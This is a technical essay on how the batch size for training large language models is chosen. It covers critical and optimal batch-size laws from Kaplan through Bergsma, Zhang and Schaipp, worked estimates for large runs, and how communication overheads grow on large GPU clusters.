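The loss L is in nats per token. At a loss of 3 nats, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e⁻³, or about 5%. Because the exponent 1/α is about 4.8, a 13% fall in the loss roughly doubles the critical batch size. The formula gives about 270,000 tokens at a loss of 4 and about 1.07 million at a loss of 3. For the largest models they could train, Kaplan and colleagues put the best batch size at 1 to 2 million tokens by the end of training.

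The formula was least reliable at very low losses. In theory, the gradient noise scale and the critical batch size grow without limit as the loss approaches the lowest value any model could reach. Kaplan and colleagues did not know that value, so they chose a formula in which the critical batch size grows without limit only as the loss approaches zero. The true minimum must be above zero because no model can predict text perfectly. At their very rough guess of 1.7 nats for the minimum, the formula gives a critical batch size of only 16 million tokens. They warned that they were not especially confident in the formula far outside the losses they had measured, and that an error there could have a major impact on training time.

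### Correcting runs for the wrong batch size

Most of the runs in the study used the same batch of 524,288 tokens for 250,000 steps, whatever the size of the model. Kaplan and colleagues could not simply have trained at the critical batch size, since it depends on the loss a run is aiming for. Instead they used the trade-off curve to work out what each run would have needed at a better batch size. If a run takes S steps and C units of compute to reach some loss with batch size B, then

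S_min = S / (1 + B_crit/B)

C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit)

S_min is the minimum number of steps, as before, and C_min is the compute needed with a very small batch. For a run that ends at a loss of 4, the critical batch size is about half the batch used, so the run could have reached the same loss with 34% of the compute or with 66% of the steps. For a run that ends at a loss of 3, the critical batch size is about twice the batch used, and the figures are 67% of the compute or 33% of the steps. The fixed batch therefore wasted the most compute in the weakest models, which made small models look less efficient than they were.

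*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) later tested this correction by tuning the batch size for each model experimentally while keeping other features of the original setup, including its long warmup. The best model size then grew with compute almost exactly as Kaplan and colleagues had calculated, which is good evidence that the trade-off curve works for small Transformers.

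### Why larger runs seemed to need few extra steps

Kaplan and colleagues recommended training at about the critical batch size, as a compromise between time and compute. On the trade-off curve, the number of steps multiplied by the number of tokens is lowest at exactly that batch size, so the recommendation suits a developer who would accept 10% more tokens for 10% fewer steps. A smaller batch suits a developer who cares more about cost. *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws* (2024) still calculated the batch size from the loss, and noted that developers could adjust the formula to favour either time or compute.

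Kaplan and colleagues found that as the compute budget C increased, the best model size N grew as C^0.73. The loss fell as C^−0.05, so by their formula the critical batch size B grew as C^0.24. Compute is 6NBS, so the number of steps S could grow only as C^0.03, an exponent so small that they thought it might be zero. With a thousand times the compute, a developer would train a model about 155 times as large, with a batch 5 times as large, for 1.2 times as many steps.

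On these figures, larger budgets would hardly lengthen training. Most of the extra compute would go into each step, which a developer can divide among more GPUs until communication slows them. Kaplan and colleagues also described a way to save steps without enlarging the batch. A model 2.2 times larger than the most efficient size reaches the same loss in 45% fewer steps but uses 20% more compute. Each step involves more arithmetic, so the run is shorter only if the developer has enough GPUs to split the larger model across.

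### The batches and ramps of large runs

OpenAI followed much of this advice with GPT-3, a large model trained on relatively little text. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the team measured the gradient noise scale during training and used it to guide batch size. The eight GPT-3 models all trained on 300 billion tokens, with batches ranging from 0.5 million tokens for the three smallest models to 3.2 million for the largest, the 175-billion-parameter model. The smallest model took about 600,000 steps and the largest about 94,000. These counts don't account for the smaller batches used at the start of training.

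Even GPT-3's batch size of 3.2 million tokens was small by the 2020 formulas, which give a critical batch size of about 14 million tokens when extrapolated to GPT-3's compute. If that figure is right, GPT-3 needed about 23% more tokens than it would have needed with very small batches to reach the same loss.

Each GPT-3 run began with a batch of 32,000 tokens and raised it linearly to the full size over the first 4 to 12 billion tokens. The loss formula supports such a ramp, since the critical batch size it gives rises from 32,000 tokens at a loss of 6.3 to 3.2 million at a loss of 2.4. But a ramp adds training steps. If the largest model's ramp covered 12 billion tokens, it took up 4% of the training text but about 16% of the steps, and a cluster built for the full batch would have been hard to keep busy during those steps.

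Other developers also enlarged the batch during training. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM started with 1 million tokens per batch and finished with 4 million. *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026) gives much the same reason for such increases as McCandlish and colleagues did, which is that noise grows relative to the gradient as training proceeds.

Few developers seem to have calculated their batch sizes as OpenAI did. In *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models*, Lau, Li and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published training recipes and concluded that developers had mostly chosen batch sizes to suit the hardware they had. They also described the batch-size ramps as heuristic and their effects as hard to assess. The batch sizes of well-known models are therefore weak evidence of where the limit lies.

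### Chinchilla and the return of long runs

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reported results from more than 400 trained models and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. This contradicted earlier advice to spend extra compute mostly on larger models. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2.

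They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used a schedule of the same length for every run and estimated the results of shorter runs from losses partway through, before the learning rate had finished falling. A shorter run with a schedule matched to its length would have reached a lower loss, so these estimates understated how well training on less text worked.

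The new result became a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 and Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, had used between 1 and 2. To test the rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher and did better on nearly every test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the 20-to-1 ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget.

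Chinchilla also took about nine times as many steps as Gopher, because it trained on nearly five times the text with half the batch size. Both runs doubled the batch size midway, Gopher from 3 to 6 million tokens and Chinchilla from 1.5 to 3 million. Each Chinchilla step involved only an eighth of the arithmetic, so the two runs would take about equally long on the same GPUs at the same MFU. But a developer adding GPUs to finish Chinchilla sooner would have far less work per step to divide among them.

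The problem gets worse as models get larger. The table uses the amounts of text that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated for each model size. The third column gives the number of steps at GPT-3's full batch size, and the last column gives the batch size that would keep the run to about 94,000 steps.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Steps with 3.2-million-token batches | Batch size for 94,000 steps (tokens) |
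|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 6,300 | 0.2 million |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 64,000 | 2.2 million |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 470,000 | 16 million |
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 1.2 million | 39 million |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 6.6 million | 226 million |

At one second per step, the trillion-parameter model would need 77 days with the smaller batch. Whether a larger batch could shorten the run depended on how fast the largest useful batch grew with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues did not study this and took their batch sizes from earlier work and rules of thumb. If the critical batch size still grew as C^0.24 while data grew as C^0.5, the number of steps would grow as C^0.26, so a thousandfold increase in compute would multiply the steps by 6, not 1.2. This estimate is rough because the exponent of 0.24 came from runs that divided their compute differently.

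### Fitting the batch size to compute

Loss is an awkward basis for choosing a batch size. A developer does not know the final loss before the run, and the constant in the formula changes with the way the model divides text into tokens. Compute is easier to use because the developer sets it in advance. Some developers therefore trained small models at several batch sizes, noted which one gave the lowest loss, and fitted a power law to total compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for DeepSeek LLM, which it described in January 2024. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, give its formula as

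B_opt = 0.292 × C^0.3271

with B_opt in tokens and C in FLOP. The result is 1 million tokens for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and about 17 million for one of Chinchilla's size. Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the batch. If data grew as C^0.5, a thousandfold increase in compute would multiply the steps by about 3.

Unlike the critical batch size, this optimal batch size gives the lowest loss for a fixed model and a fixed amount of text, regardless of training time. Very small batches made the loss worse in Bergsma and colleagues' runs, for reasons they could not fully explain, although the original trade-off curve implies that the smallest possible batch is optimal.

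They also object that a formula with a single answer is inflexible. A developer with a tight deadline may want a batch well above the optimum, and DeepSeek's formula does not show how much more training text that would require. Still, the formula worked fairly well as a practical guide. For a range of modern model sizes, its values mostly fell between the optimal and critical batch sizes that Bergsma and colleagues estimated.

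### Four quantities that grew together

*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) notes that studies of this kind typically assumed a power law and fitted its constants. A good fit did not show that the developer had chosen the right variable. Larger models usually trained on more text, used more compute and reached a lower loss, so a batch size that correlated with one of these correlated with all of them. Kaplan and colleagues had compared two model sizes at the same loss, which gave some evidence against a direct effect of model size. But the loss fell as each model processed more text, so they could not tell whether the loss or the amount of text mattered. Bergsma and colleagues later found that a power law in the loss held only among runs with the same model size or the same number of tokens per parameter.

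If every run behind DeepSeek's formula had used 20 tokens per parameter, compute would be proportional to the square of the parameter count, N, and to the square of the number of training tokens, D. The formula could then be rewritten as 1.40 × N^0.654 or as 0.197 × D^0.654, and all three versions would fit the runs equally well. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, each gives a batch size of 17 million tokens. The choice of variable matters for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens, which takes the same compute but gets a different batch size from each version.

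| Variable in the formula | Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Duration at one second per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 3.9 million | 3.6 million | 42 days |
| Compute | 17 million | 800,000 | 9 days |
| Training tokens | 78 million | 180,000 | 2 days |

Developers could not use these fits to predict whether a large cluster would finish such a run in days or weeks. That prediction required experiments that varied data and model size separately, which researchers began to publish in 2024.

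## The limit found to grow with training data, from 2024

In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues varied data and model size one at a time to separate their effects. They trained Transformers of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text, with batches from about 33,000 to 8.4 million tokens. For each model they chose a target loss, usually its held-out loss after training on about 20 tokens per parameter with a batch of 131,000 tokens. They then counted the steps the model needed to reach that loss at other batch sizes.

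Ordinary learning-rate schedules make this kind of counting difficult. A run reaches its best loss only after the learning rate has fallen, so a developer must fix the length of the run in advance, and here the length was the unknown. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the learning rate constant after warmup and evaluated a running average of the parameters:

new average = τ × old average + (1 − τ) × current parameters

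The averaging removes much of the noise that a falling learning rate would remove, and a run can continue until it reaches the target. Compared with a well-tuned cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls along a cosine curve, this method did slightly worse at small batch sizes and better at batch sizes above about 520,000 tokens.

### Changing data and model size separately

In three comparisons, Zhang and colleagues measured the 20% threshold, the batch size at which a run needs 20% more tokens than it would at the best batch size.

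| What changed | What stayed fixed | Growth of the 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Model size N and training tokens D together | About 20 tokens per parameter | N^0.47 |
| Training tokens, 1.7 to 24.6 billion | 302 million parameters | D^0.47 |
| Model size, 151 million to 1.2 billion | 3.07 billion tokens | N^0.087 |

With these exponents, eight times as much text raises the threshold by a factor of 2.7, while a model eight times as large raises it by only 20%. The curves of steps against batch size show this more directly. The second comparison used the same five amounts of text as the first, and models of different sizes had nearly the same curve when they trained on the same amount.

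This is hard to reconcile with Kaplan and colleagues' formula, in which the critical batch size depends on the loss. The larger models in the third comparison had lower target losses, so by that formula their critical batch sizes should have been noticeably larger.

Zhang and colleagues varied how much text a model processed before it reached its target, and they use "data size" and "training duration" interchangeably. Their finding therefore agrees with McCandlish and colleagues' observation that the useful batch size grows as training proceeds. It is also compatible with the finding by Shallue and colleagues and Golmant and colleagues that dataset size made little difference, because those studies varied the size of the collection from which a model drew its examples.

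Several other choices had little effect on the batch size at which training began to lose efficiency. This threshold was about the same for models that read 512 to 4,096 tokens at a time, and enlarging a model from 151 to 604 million parameters had the same effect on it whether the extra parameters made the model wider or deeper. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, improved the loss a little but barely changed the threshold.

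With an exponent of 0.47, ten times as much text allows a batch about 3 times as large, so the run can use more GPUs but still takes longer, with 3.4 times as many steps. If model and data grow together at 20 tokens per parameter, the threshold grows as about C^0.24, where C is compute. Kaplan and colleagues' results give the same exponent, although the explanation has changed.

### Why data could matter more than model size

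Zhang and colleagues give a separate theoretical argument for each half of the result. The argument about model size uses a known property of very wide neural networks. With suitable initial parameters and learning rates, and the same batches in the same order, all networks beyond a certain width follow almost the same loss curve. If this holds at every batch size, the networks need the same number of steps to reach a given loss, so the critical batch size stops growing with width.

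The argument holds only for networks so wide that further width no longer lowers the loss. Larger language models still reach lower losses on the same text, so the tested models were probably not at that limit. The theorem makes the finding plausible, but it does not show why the threshold already barely changed with model size at 151 million parameters.

To study the effect of data, they analysed linear regression trained by plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate, in one pass over D examples. The final error combines what remains of the initial error, which shrinks as the parameters move further from their starting point, with error caused by noise in the data. For a fixed D, both parts depend on the learning rate and batch size only through the ratio of learning rate to batch size. A higher ratio removes more of the initial error but adds more error from noise.

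When noise is the main problem, the best ratio falls as D grows. A developer can lower the ratio either by reducing the learning rate or by enlarging the batch. The two give errors of the same order, but the larger batch takes fewer steps. The largest batch that preserves the best rate of improvement grows as

B ∝ D^(1 − p/min(q, 2p + 1))

Here p describes how quickly the variation in the inputs falls from one direction to the next, and q describes how quickly each direction's contribution to the answer falls. Both are above 1, and the formula applies when q is greater than p. Otherwise the remaining initial error dominates, and the best batch is a single example. Depending on p and q, the exponent can range from 0 to nearly two thirds, so the theory allows 0.47 but does not predict it. The theory does not cover Adam or neural networks.

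### A second measurement with falling learning rates

Bergsma and colleagues, at the chip company Cerebras, reached a similar conclusion in 2025 by a different method. They trained about 400 models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters on SlimPajama, a cleaner text collection than C4, using between 20 and 1,280 tokens per parameter. Their learning rate fell linearly to zero, which is closer to how developers train large models. To find how much text each batch size needed, they worked in three steps:

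1. For a given model and batch size, they trained on several different amounts of text, each time with a complete learning-rate schedule. They fitted a curve to the final losses, L(D) = E + c / D^β, where E, c and β are constants for that model and batch size.
2. They chose a target loss and read off the curve how many tokens would reach it, D = (c / (L − E))^(1/β).
3. They repeated this for every batch size, divided tokens by batch size to get steps, and fitted McCandlish and colleagues' trade-off curve to the pairs to get B_crit.

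One set of runs can work for many target losses this way, but only those within or very near the range of measured losses, because the fitted curves were unreliable beyond it.

Batch sizes can be compared fairly only if each one has suitable settings. Bergsma and colleagues found that the best weight decay rose in proportion to the batch size until the batch approached B_crit. For a 610-million-parameter model, adjusting the weight decay gave a lower loss than adjusting the learning rate at six of eight batch sizes. They therefore tuned weight decay directly in most of the smaller runs and predicted it from a fitted law in the largest ones.

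Both batch sizes followed power laws in the amount of data. The optimal batch size B_opt grew as about D^0.38, with an R² of 0.984 (1 would be a perfect fit). B_crit grew as D_min^0.46 in a fit to only the smaller runs. Repeated fits to random samples of all the points mostly gave exponents between 0.49 and 0.53. The fit for B_crit was looser, with an R² of 0.940. Part of the difference between the exponents came from the 111-million-parameter models, whose critical batch sizes fell below the trend when they trained on very large amounts of text for their size. This could mean that model size still matters at the extremes.

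The evidence at 3.3 billion parameters comes from only two runs. One used batches of 4.1 million tokens and 23 tokens per parameter, and the other used batches of 8.3 million tokens and 30 tokens per parameter. Their losses were almost identical, at 2.1688 and 2.1695. Treating them as equal gives a B_crit of 9.4 million tokens, close to the 8.7 million that the law predicts. The agreement is encouraging, but if the second run had needed 4% fewer tokens to match the first, the same calculation would have given about 12 million.

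Bergsma and colleagues also compared the law with an older result for BERT, a Google language model. They estimated B_crit at about 12 million tokens for BERT's 85 billion training tokens. The developers of LAMB, an optimizer for large batches, had greatly cut BERT's training time with batches of 4 million tokens, but saw no further speedup when they doubled the batch from 8.4 to 16.8 million. The estimate has the right order of magnitude, but the trade-off curve predicts that the last doubling would still have cut the number of steps by about 30%. In this case, the benefit ended more abruptly than the curve predicts.

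### Converting between the definitions

Like "critical batch size", "optimal batch size" has two meanings, according to *OpenGNS* (2026), a dataset of gradient-noise measurements. It can mean the batch size that gives the lowest loss on a fixed amount of text, or a batch size that a developer can use without any overhead. Values from different papers are therefore comparable only after conversion.

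Zhang and colleagues fitted their step counts with

S = a + b/B

where a and b are constants for each target loss. This is the trade-off curve in another form, with a = S_min and b = D_min, so b/a is B_crit.

At the best batch size the run needs aB_opt + b tokens. To find the 20% threshold, we set the number of tokens equal to 1.2 times that amount:

aB + b = 1.2 (aB_opt + b)

B = 0.2 b/a + 1.2 B_opt = 0.2 B_crit + 1.2 B_opt

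The threshold is one fifth of B_crit when B_opt is tiny compared with B_crit, and closer to B_crit otherwise. Zhang and colleagues used a B_opt of 131,000 tokens for every model. The table applies the conversion to their fitted constants, and its last column gives the B_crit that Bergsma and colleagues' law predicts for the same amount of text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 20% threshold (tokens) | B_crit from the same fit (tokens) | B_crit predicted from training tokens |
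|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 0.38 million | 1.1 million | 1.8 million |
| 151 million | 3.1 billion | 0.49 million | 1.7 million | 2.3 million |
| 302 million | 6.1 billion | 0.71 million | 2.8 million | 3.2 million |
| 604 million | 12.3 billion | 0.97 million | 4.0 million | 4.4 million |
| 1.2 billion | 24.6 billion | 1.3 million | 5.7 million | 6.1 million |

B_crit is 2.9 times the threshold for the smallest model and 4.4 times for the largest. Under the same definition, the two studies' values differ by less than 10% for the two largest models, despite different text, schedules and tuning, which is good evidence that they measured the same thing.

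The exponents agree less well than they appear to. Bergsma and colleagues call the match between 0.47 and 0.46 striking, but 0.47 is the exponent for the 20% threshold and 0.46 is the exponent for B_crit. In the table, B_crit from the first study grows roughly as D^0.62. The threshold grows more slowly because it includes the fixed term 1.2 B_opt, which makes up a large part of it for the smallest models. Bergsma and colleagues left this term out when they multiplied the threshold by five to compare the laws.

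The constant in the threshold law has caused confusion too. The law is

20% threshold = 22.91 × D^0.47

and the paper gives D in billions of tokens. Its own forecasts match the formula only if D is in millions of tokens and the batch is in sequences of 512 tokens. With both quantities in plain tokens, the constant becomes 17.75, which is the value in an earlier version of the paper, so the two versions state the same law. Bergsma and colleagues took 22.91 to be the constant for plain tokens and concluded that the other study's coefficient was 19% higher than theirs. With 17.75 it is about 8% lower.

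Developers who apply the law can make the same mistake. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study of how to select training text, used the law to set batch sizes for runs of 1 to 152 billion tokens. It also took 22.91 as the constant for plain tokens, which makes the batch 29% too large. The researchers then reduced the result by 20% as a precaution, which happened to cancel nearly all of the error, and rounded down to a power of two.

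Zhang and colleagues also give laws for other overheads, 20.67 × D^0.48 for 10% and 30.50 × D^0.44 for 50%. If these use the same units, they cannot both hold beyond about 17 billion tokens, where the batch size for 50% overhead would fall below that for 10%. The finding that the limit grows with data does not depend on these constants, but they are not precise enough to set the batch size of a much larger run.

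### Why very small batches also do worse

The trade-off curve cannot explain why very small batches give worse results. When Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model on 12.1 billion tokens at eight batch sizes, the loss was lowest near the middle of the range.

| Batch (tokens) | Loss with tuned weight decay |
|---|---|
| 129,000 | 2.579 |
| 258,000 | 2.565 |
| 516,000 | 2.563 |
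| 1.03 million | 2.570 |
| 2.06 million | 2.592 |
| 4.13 million | 2.637 |

Unsuitable optimizer settings may cause much of the penalty at small batch sizes. With the standard weight decay, the loss at a batch size of 129,000 tokens was 2.595, so tuning weight decay alone removed half of the gap in loss to the best batch size. Bergsma and colleagues did not retune the decay rates that control Adam's running averages, and they suggest that these may account for some of the remaining gap.

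Zhang and colleagues did retune one of those rates, β₂, which sets how many past steps Adam averages over to estimate the typical size of a gradient. The usual value, 0.95, averages over roughly 20 steps. With a small batch, 20 steps cover little text, so the estimate is noisy. Values of 0.99 to 0.9995, which average over roughly 100 to 2,000 steps, worked much better for small batches. With those settings, doubling the batch size roughly halved the number of steps needed, for batches from 33,000 to about 520,000 tokens, much as the original curve predicts.

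So the optimum may partly reflect how developers usually configure AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay that most of them use, rather than a general limit on small batches. A developer who keeps the usual settings still needs a formula that includes the optimum.

### A law with separate terms for batch size and steps

In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, published in July 2026, Fabian Schaipp proposes a formula for the loss that makes both very small and very large batches inefficient. It treats batch size and steps as separate quantities:

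L = E + c_N / N^α + c_B / B^β + c_S / S^γ

The constants c_N, c_B and c_S and the three exponents come from fitting the formula to training runs. The c_B term is the penalty for noisy updates and the c_S term is the penalty for making too few of them. With a fixed amount of text, S = D/B, so enlarging the batch reduces the first penalty and increases the second. Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives

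B_opt = (β c_B / (γ c_S))^(1/(β + γ)) × D^(γ/(β + γ))

If the two exponents were equal, the optimal batch would grow as the square root of the data. The formula has some support from optimization theory, where an upper bound on the loss for a related family of methods contains the terms 1/√B and 1/√S.

Schaipp fitted the law to two datasets of AdamW runs. The first, released by Li and colleagues in 2025, has about 3,000 runs that took nearly a million GPU-hours. Schaipp used the best learning rate for each of 300 combinations of model size, batch size and amount of data. The models have 59 million to 1.07 billion parameters, and the batches range from 32,000 to 4.2 million tokens. The second dataset, from the OpenEuroLLM project, has 212 such combinations, with models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters. From each dataset, he held back the runs with the most training text for each model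 size to test the fit.

On the first dataset β was 0.139 and γ was 0.182, which gives

B_opt = 0.667 × D^0.566

For 100 billion training tokens, the optimal batch size is 1.1 million tokens. The two penalties together add 1.243 to the loss at a batch size of 1 million tokens, compared with 1.279 at 250,000 and 1.268 at 4 million. The formula also implies that training with too small a batch can never reach a given loss, because adding steps does not remove the c_B term. The curve that Zhou and colleagues derived for the warmup-stable-decay schedule has the same property.

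Fitting the law takes far fewer runs than searching directly for the best batch size, because the fit also uses runs at batch sizes other than the best. With only two randomly chosen batch sizes for each combination of model and data, which cut the runs from 246 to 68, the exponent changed only from 0.566 to 0.555. A power law fitted directly to the better batch size in each pair gave a useless exponent of 0.210.

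How much does a developer lose by missing the optimum? The three-term law was not accurate enough to answer this, since its predicted losses were noticeably off for the smallest and largest amounts of text. Schaipp therefore fitted a simpler curve to each combination of model size and data:

L = E′ + u / B^δ + v × B^δ

He then found the batch sizes whose loss was no worse than that of the best batch size trained on 5% less text. The largest was roughly four times the smallest. The curve of loss against the logarithm of B is symmetric around its lowest point, so this range runs from about half the optimal batch size to about twice it. The width of the range changed little with the amount of text. Bergsma and colleagues' laws give a similar result at the upper end, where training at twice the optimal batch size would take about 7 to 9% more text.

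The three-term law also reproduces the pattern in Zhang and colleagues' three comparisons, but this is weak evidence that model size does not matter. The formula has no term combining N with B, so the optimal batch it gives cannot depend on model size. When Schaipp fitted each model size separately, without this assumption, the fits implied exponents for B_opt between about 0.45 and 0.79, with the higher values mostly in the smaller models. The separate fits predicted the held-out losses slightly worse than the joint law on the first dataset and better on the second.

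Other parts of the fit are less believable. On the first dataset, the fitted E was almost zero, which would mean that a large enough model could predict text perfectly. Forcing E up to 0.73 hardly changed the optimal batch sizes. The law's split of compute between parameters and tokens also differs quite a lot from that of an ordinary Chinchilla fit, and Schaipp recommends against using the law to choose that split.

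Other formulas could also describe the optimum. Von Rütte and colleagues (2026), whose work Schaipp discusses, kept the trade-off curve's form but wrote it in terms of steps and batch size:

((S/S_min)^α − 1) × ((B/B_min)^α − 1) = 1

Here B_min is the smallest usable batch. Their version gives the least text needed to reach a chosen loss, while the three-term law gives the lowest loss reachable with a chosen amount of text.

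### Applying the laws to large runs

For the 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the laws give these batch sizes:

| Quantity | Batch (tokens) | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| B_opt | 2.8 million | D^0.38 law |
| B_opt | 5.0 million | Three-term law |
| 20% threshold | 9.1 million | D^0.47 law |
| B_crit | 39 million | D^0.46 law |
| B_crit | About 70 million | D^0.62 trend in the converted fits |

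With 22.91 as the constant for plain tokens, the threshold would be 11.7 million instead of 9.1 million. Extrapolation adds more uncertainty than that. Zhang and colleagues' fit ends at 24.6 billion tokens, and 1.4 trillion is 57 times as many. Bergsma and colleagues compared several batch sizes on up to about 140 billion tokens, which is still only a tenth of 1.4 trillion.

Even so, these estimates narrow the answer to a question the original theory left open. If B_crit is between 39 and 70 million tokens, raising the batch from 4 to 32 million tokens on eight times as many GPUs would finish the run 4.8 to 5.8 times faster, as long as each step takes the same time. The larger batch would need 46 to 82% more text than the theoretical minimum.

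The laws also help in choosing a batch size for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 14 trillion tokens, for which the older formulas gave batches from 3.9 to 78 million tokens. If the limit depends on the amount of data, 3.9 million is needlessly small. The D^0.46 law puts B_crit at about 114 million, so a batch of 78 million would need about 68% more text than the minimum. At one second per step, the run would take about three and a half days, compared with two if it needed no extra text. With a batch of 27 million, near the 20% threshold, it would take about a week. Bergsma and colleagues conclude that small models trained on a lot of text can be a good choice when time is short.

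The largest model in any of these studies has 3.3 billion parameters, about a twentieth of the 70 billion in the example. With an exponent of 0.087 for model size, the limit would be only about 30% higher for the larger model. But Zhang and colleagues measured that exponent at a single amount of text, on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, and the separate fits to Li and colleagues' runs suggest that the effect of data may vary with model size.

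All the laws also come from runs that used their text only once, so they do not show whether D should count every token processed or only the distinct ones. Min's extreme example has 10 trillion tokens repeated 214 times. For that run, the threshold law gives a batch of 23 million tokens if D counts only distinct tokens and about 285 million if it counts all of them. Min's projection used a batch of only about 6 million tokens.

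These experiments also kept the batch size fixed during each run, unlike those in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, and nearly all of them used Adam or AdamW. Schaipp notes that Muon, a newer optimizer, allows larger batches, so at least the constants in these laws probably depend on the optimizer.

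## What communication costs as clusters grow

On eight times the GPUs, the 70-billion-parameter run would finish 4.8 to 5.8 times sooner only if each step took as long as on the smaller cluster. In practice steps usually get slower. The time for one step is roughly

time per step = arithmetic + exposed communication + pipeline idle time + waiting for slow machines

Exposed communication is data exchange that a GPU cannot overlap with arithmetic. With a fixed batch, adding GPUs reduces the time each one spends on arithmetic per training step. If the batch grows in proportion to the cluster, that time stays constant, and model FLOPs utilization (MFU) falls only because exposed communication and other overheads take longer.

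### Why the waiting grows

Under fully sharded data parallelism, every GPU depends on two collective operations, which are exchanges that a whole group of GPUs carries out together. An all-gather sends each GPU the slices of the parameters that the others store. A reduce-scatter adds up the gradients and leaves each GPU with the total for its own slice. When Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, tested them, NVIDIA's communication library ran both only as a ring, in which each GPU passes data to its neighbour until everything has gone round. For G GPUs, a ring takes about

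time ≈ (G − 1) × a + ((G − 1)/G) × Q/W

where Q is the amount of data in bytes, W is the bandwidth and a is a fixed delay for each hop. The second term hardly changes once G is large, but the first keeps growing in proportion to the cluster.

One layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model has about 200 million parameters, or 400 MB at two bytes each. A GPU running at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second takes about 8 milliseconds to run that layer's forward pass on 8,192 tokens. Suppose the ring moves 400 GB per second and each hop adds 5 microseconds. Gathering the layer then takes 1.6 milliseconds on 128 GPUs, well within the 8 milliseconds each GPU spends computing the previous layer. On 2,048 GPUs it takes 11 milliseconds, so the GPUs have to wait.

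This affects the all-reduce of plain data parallelism less, because the library can run it as a tree, in which GPUs combine their gradients in small groups, then combine the groups' totals, and so on. Doubling the cluster adds only about one more level to the tree.

Slow machines are a separate problem. No GPU can start the next step until the slowest one has finished, so delays that are rare on any one GPU become common across a large cluster. If each GPU has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a delay in any step, delays affect 1.3% of steps on 128 GPUs, 19% on 2,048 and 81% on 16,384. *When Scaling Fails* (Gopalan and Ali, 2026) traces such delays to congestion on shared network links, uneven paths between GPUs and network cards, and background software. According to the paper, congestion can build up on a few links while average network use still looks low, so engineers often blame the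 model or the training software.

### Measurements on up to 2,048 H100s

Fernandez and colleagues, at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, measured these losses on Llama 2 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, using sequences of 4,096 tokens. They ran each configuration for 60 steps and averaged the last 50. Their figures therefore measure training speed, but not time lost to breakdowns or how much the models learned.

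In their growing-batch experiment, each GPU processed two sequences per training step of a 7-billion-parameter model, using only sharded data parallelism. Up to 128 GPUs, most of the communication overlapped with computation, but beyond that the GPUs spent more time waiting for data. From 128 to 2,048 GPUs, throughput per GPU fell by 37%, while power per GPU fell by only 6%, because a waiting GPU draws almost as much power as a busy one. The table is derived from their figures.

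| GPUs | Batch (tokens) | Parallelism | Throughput per GPU | Power per GPU | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.05 million | Sharded data only | 100% | 658 W | 100% |
| 2,048 | 16.8 million | Sharded data only | 63% | 620 W | 150% |
| 2,048 | 16.8 million | Sharded data and tensor | 96% | 650 W | 103% |

As the last row shows, adding tensor parallelism raised throughput on 2,048 GPUs by 53%, recovering nearly all of the 37% loss. Most of that loss therefore came from a layout that no longer suited the cluster. When four GPUs share each copy of the model, the rings for parameters and gradients have 512 members instead of 2,048, and the extra communication inside each layer stays on the fast links within a server.

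Narayanan and colleagues' advice to split a model only as far as memory requires came from experiments with unsharded data parallelism, whose all-reduce scales well to large groups. With sharding, Fernandez and colleagues found that adding tensor parallelism over 2 or 4 GPUs matched or beat sharded data parallelism alone on more than 128 H100s. Pipeline parallelism over 2 or 4 stages also helped in a search on 256 GPUs with a batch of 512 sequences. Performance fell again when the model was split over more than 8 GPUs, because the traffic then had to leave the server. They did not test hybrid sharding, which keeps the slices within a small group of GPUs and copies them across groups. This should also shorten the rings.

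The fixed-batch results are worse, even with the best parallelism strategy at each size. With 32 sequences per batch, MFU fell from 40% on 16 GPUs to under 15% on 256, so sixteen times the GPUs made training at most six times as fast. The batch of 131,000 tokens is tiny for a modern run, but each GPU's share is realistic. It fell from 8,192 tokens to 512, close to the 490 in the example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 8,192 GPUs. For models of 7 and 70 billion parameters, going from 512 to 2,048 GPUs at a fixed batch lowered MFU by more than 30%, so four times the GPUs made training less than 2.8 times as fast.

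Throughput is higher when the batch grows with the cluster, but that experiment also multiplied the batch by 16, and a larger batch needs more text to reach the same loss. Suppose the 7-billion-parameter model needs about 140 billion tokens. Under the law of Bergsma and colleagues, B_crit is about 13.6 million tokens for that amount of text, so a batch of 1.05 million has a token overhead of 8% and a batch of 16.8 million has one of 124%. For a model this small, that overhead reduces the speedup more than the network does. With sharded data parallelism alone, the larger cluster processes text 10 times as fast but reaches the same loss only 4.8 times as fast. With tensor parallelism it reaches that loss 7.4 times as fast, and a perfect network would raise that only to 7.7.

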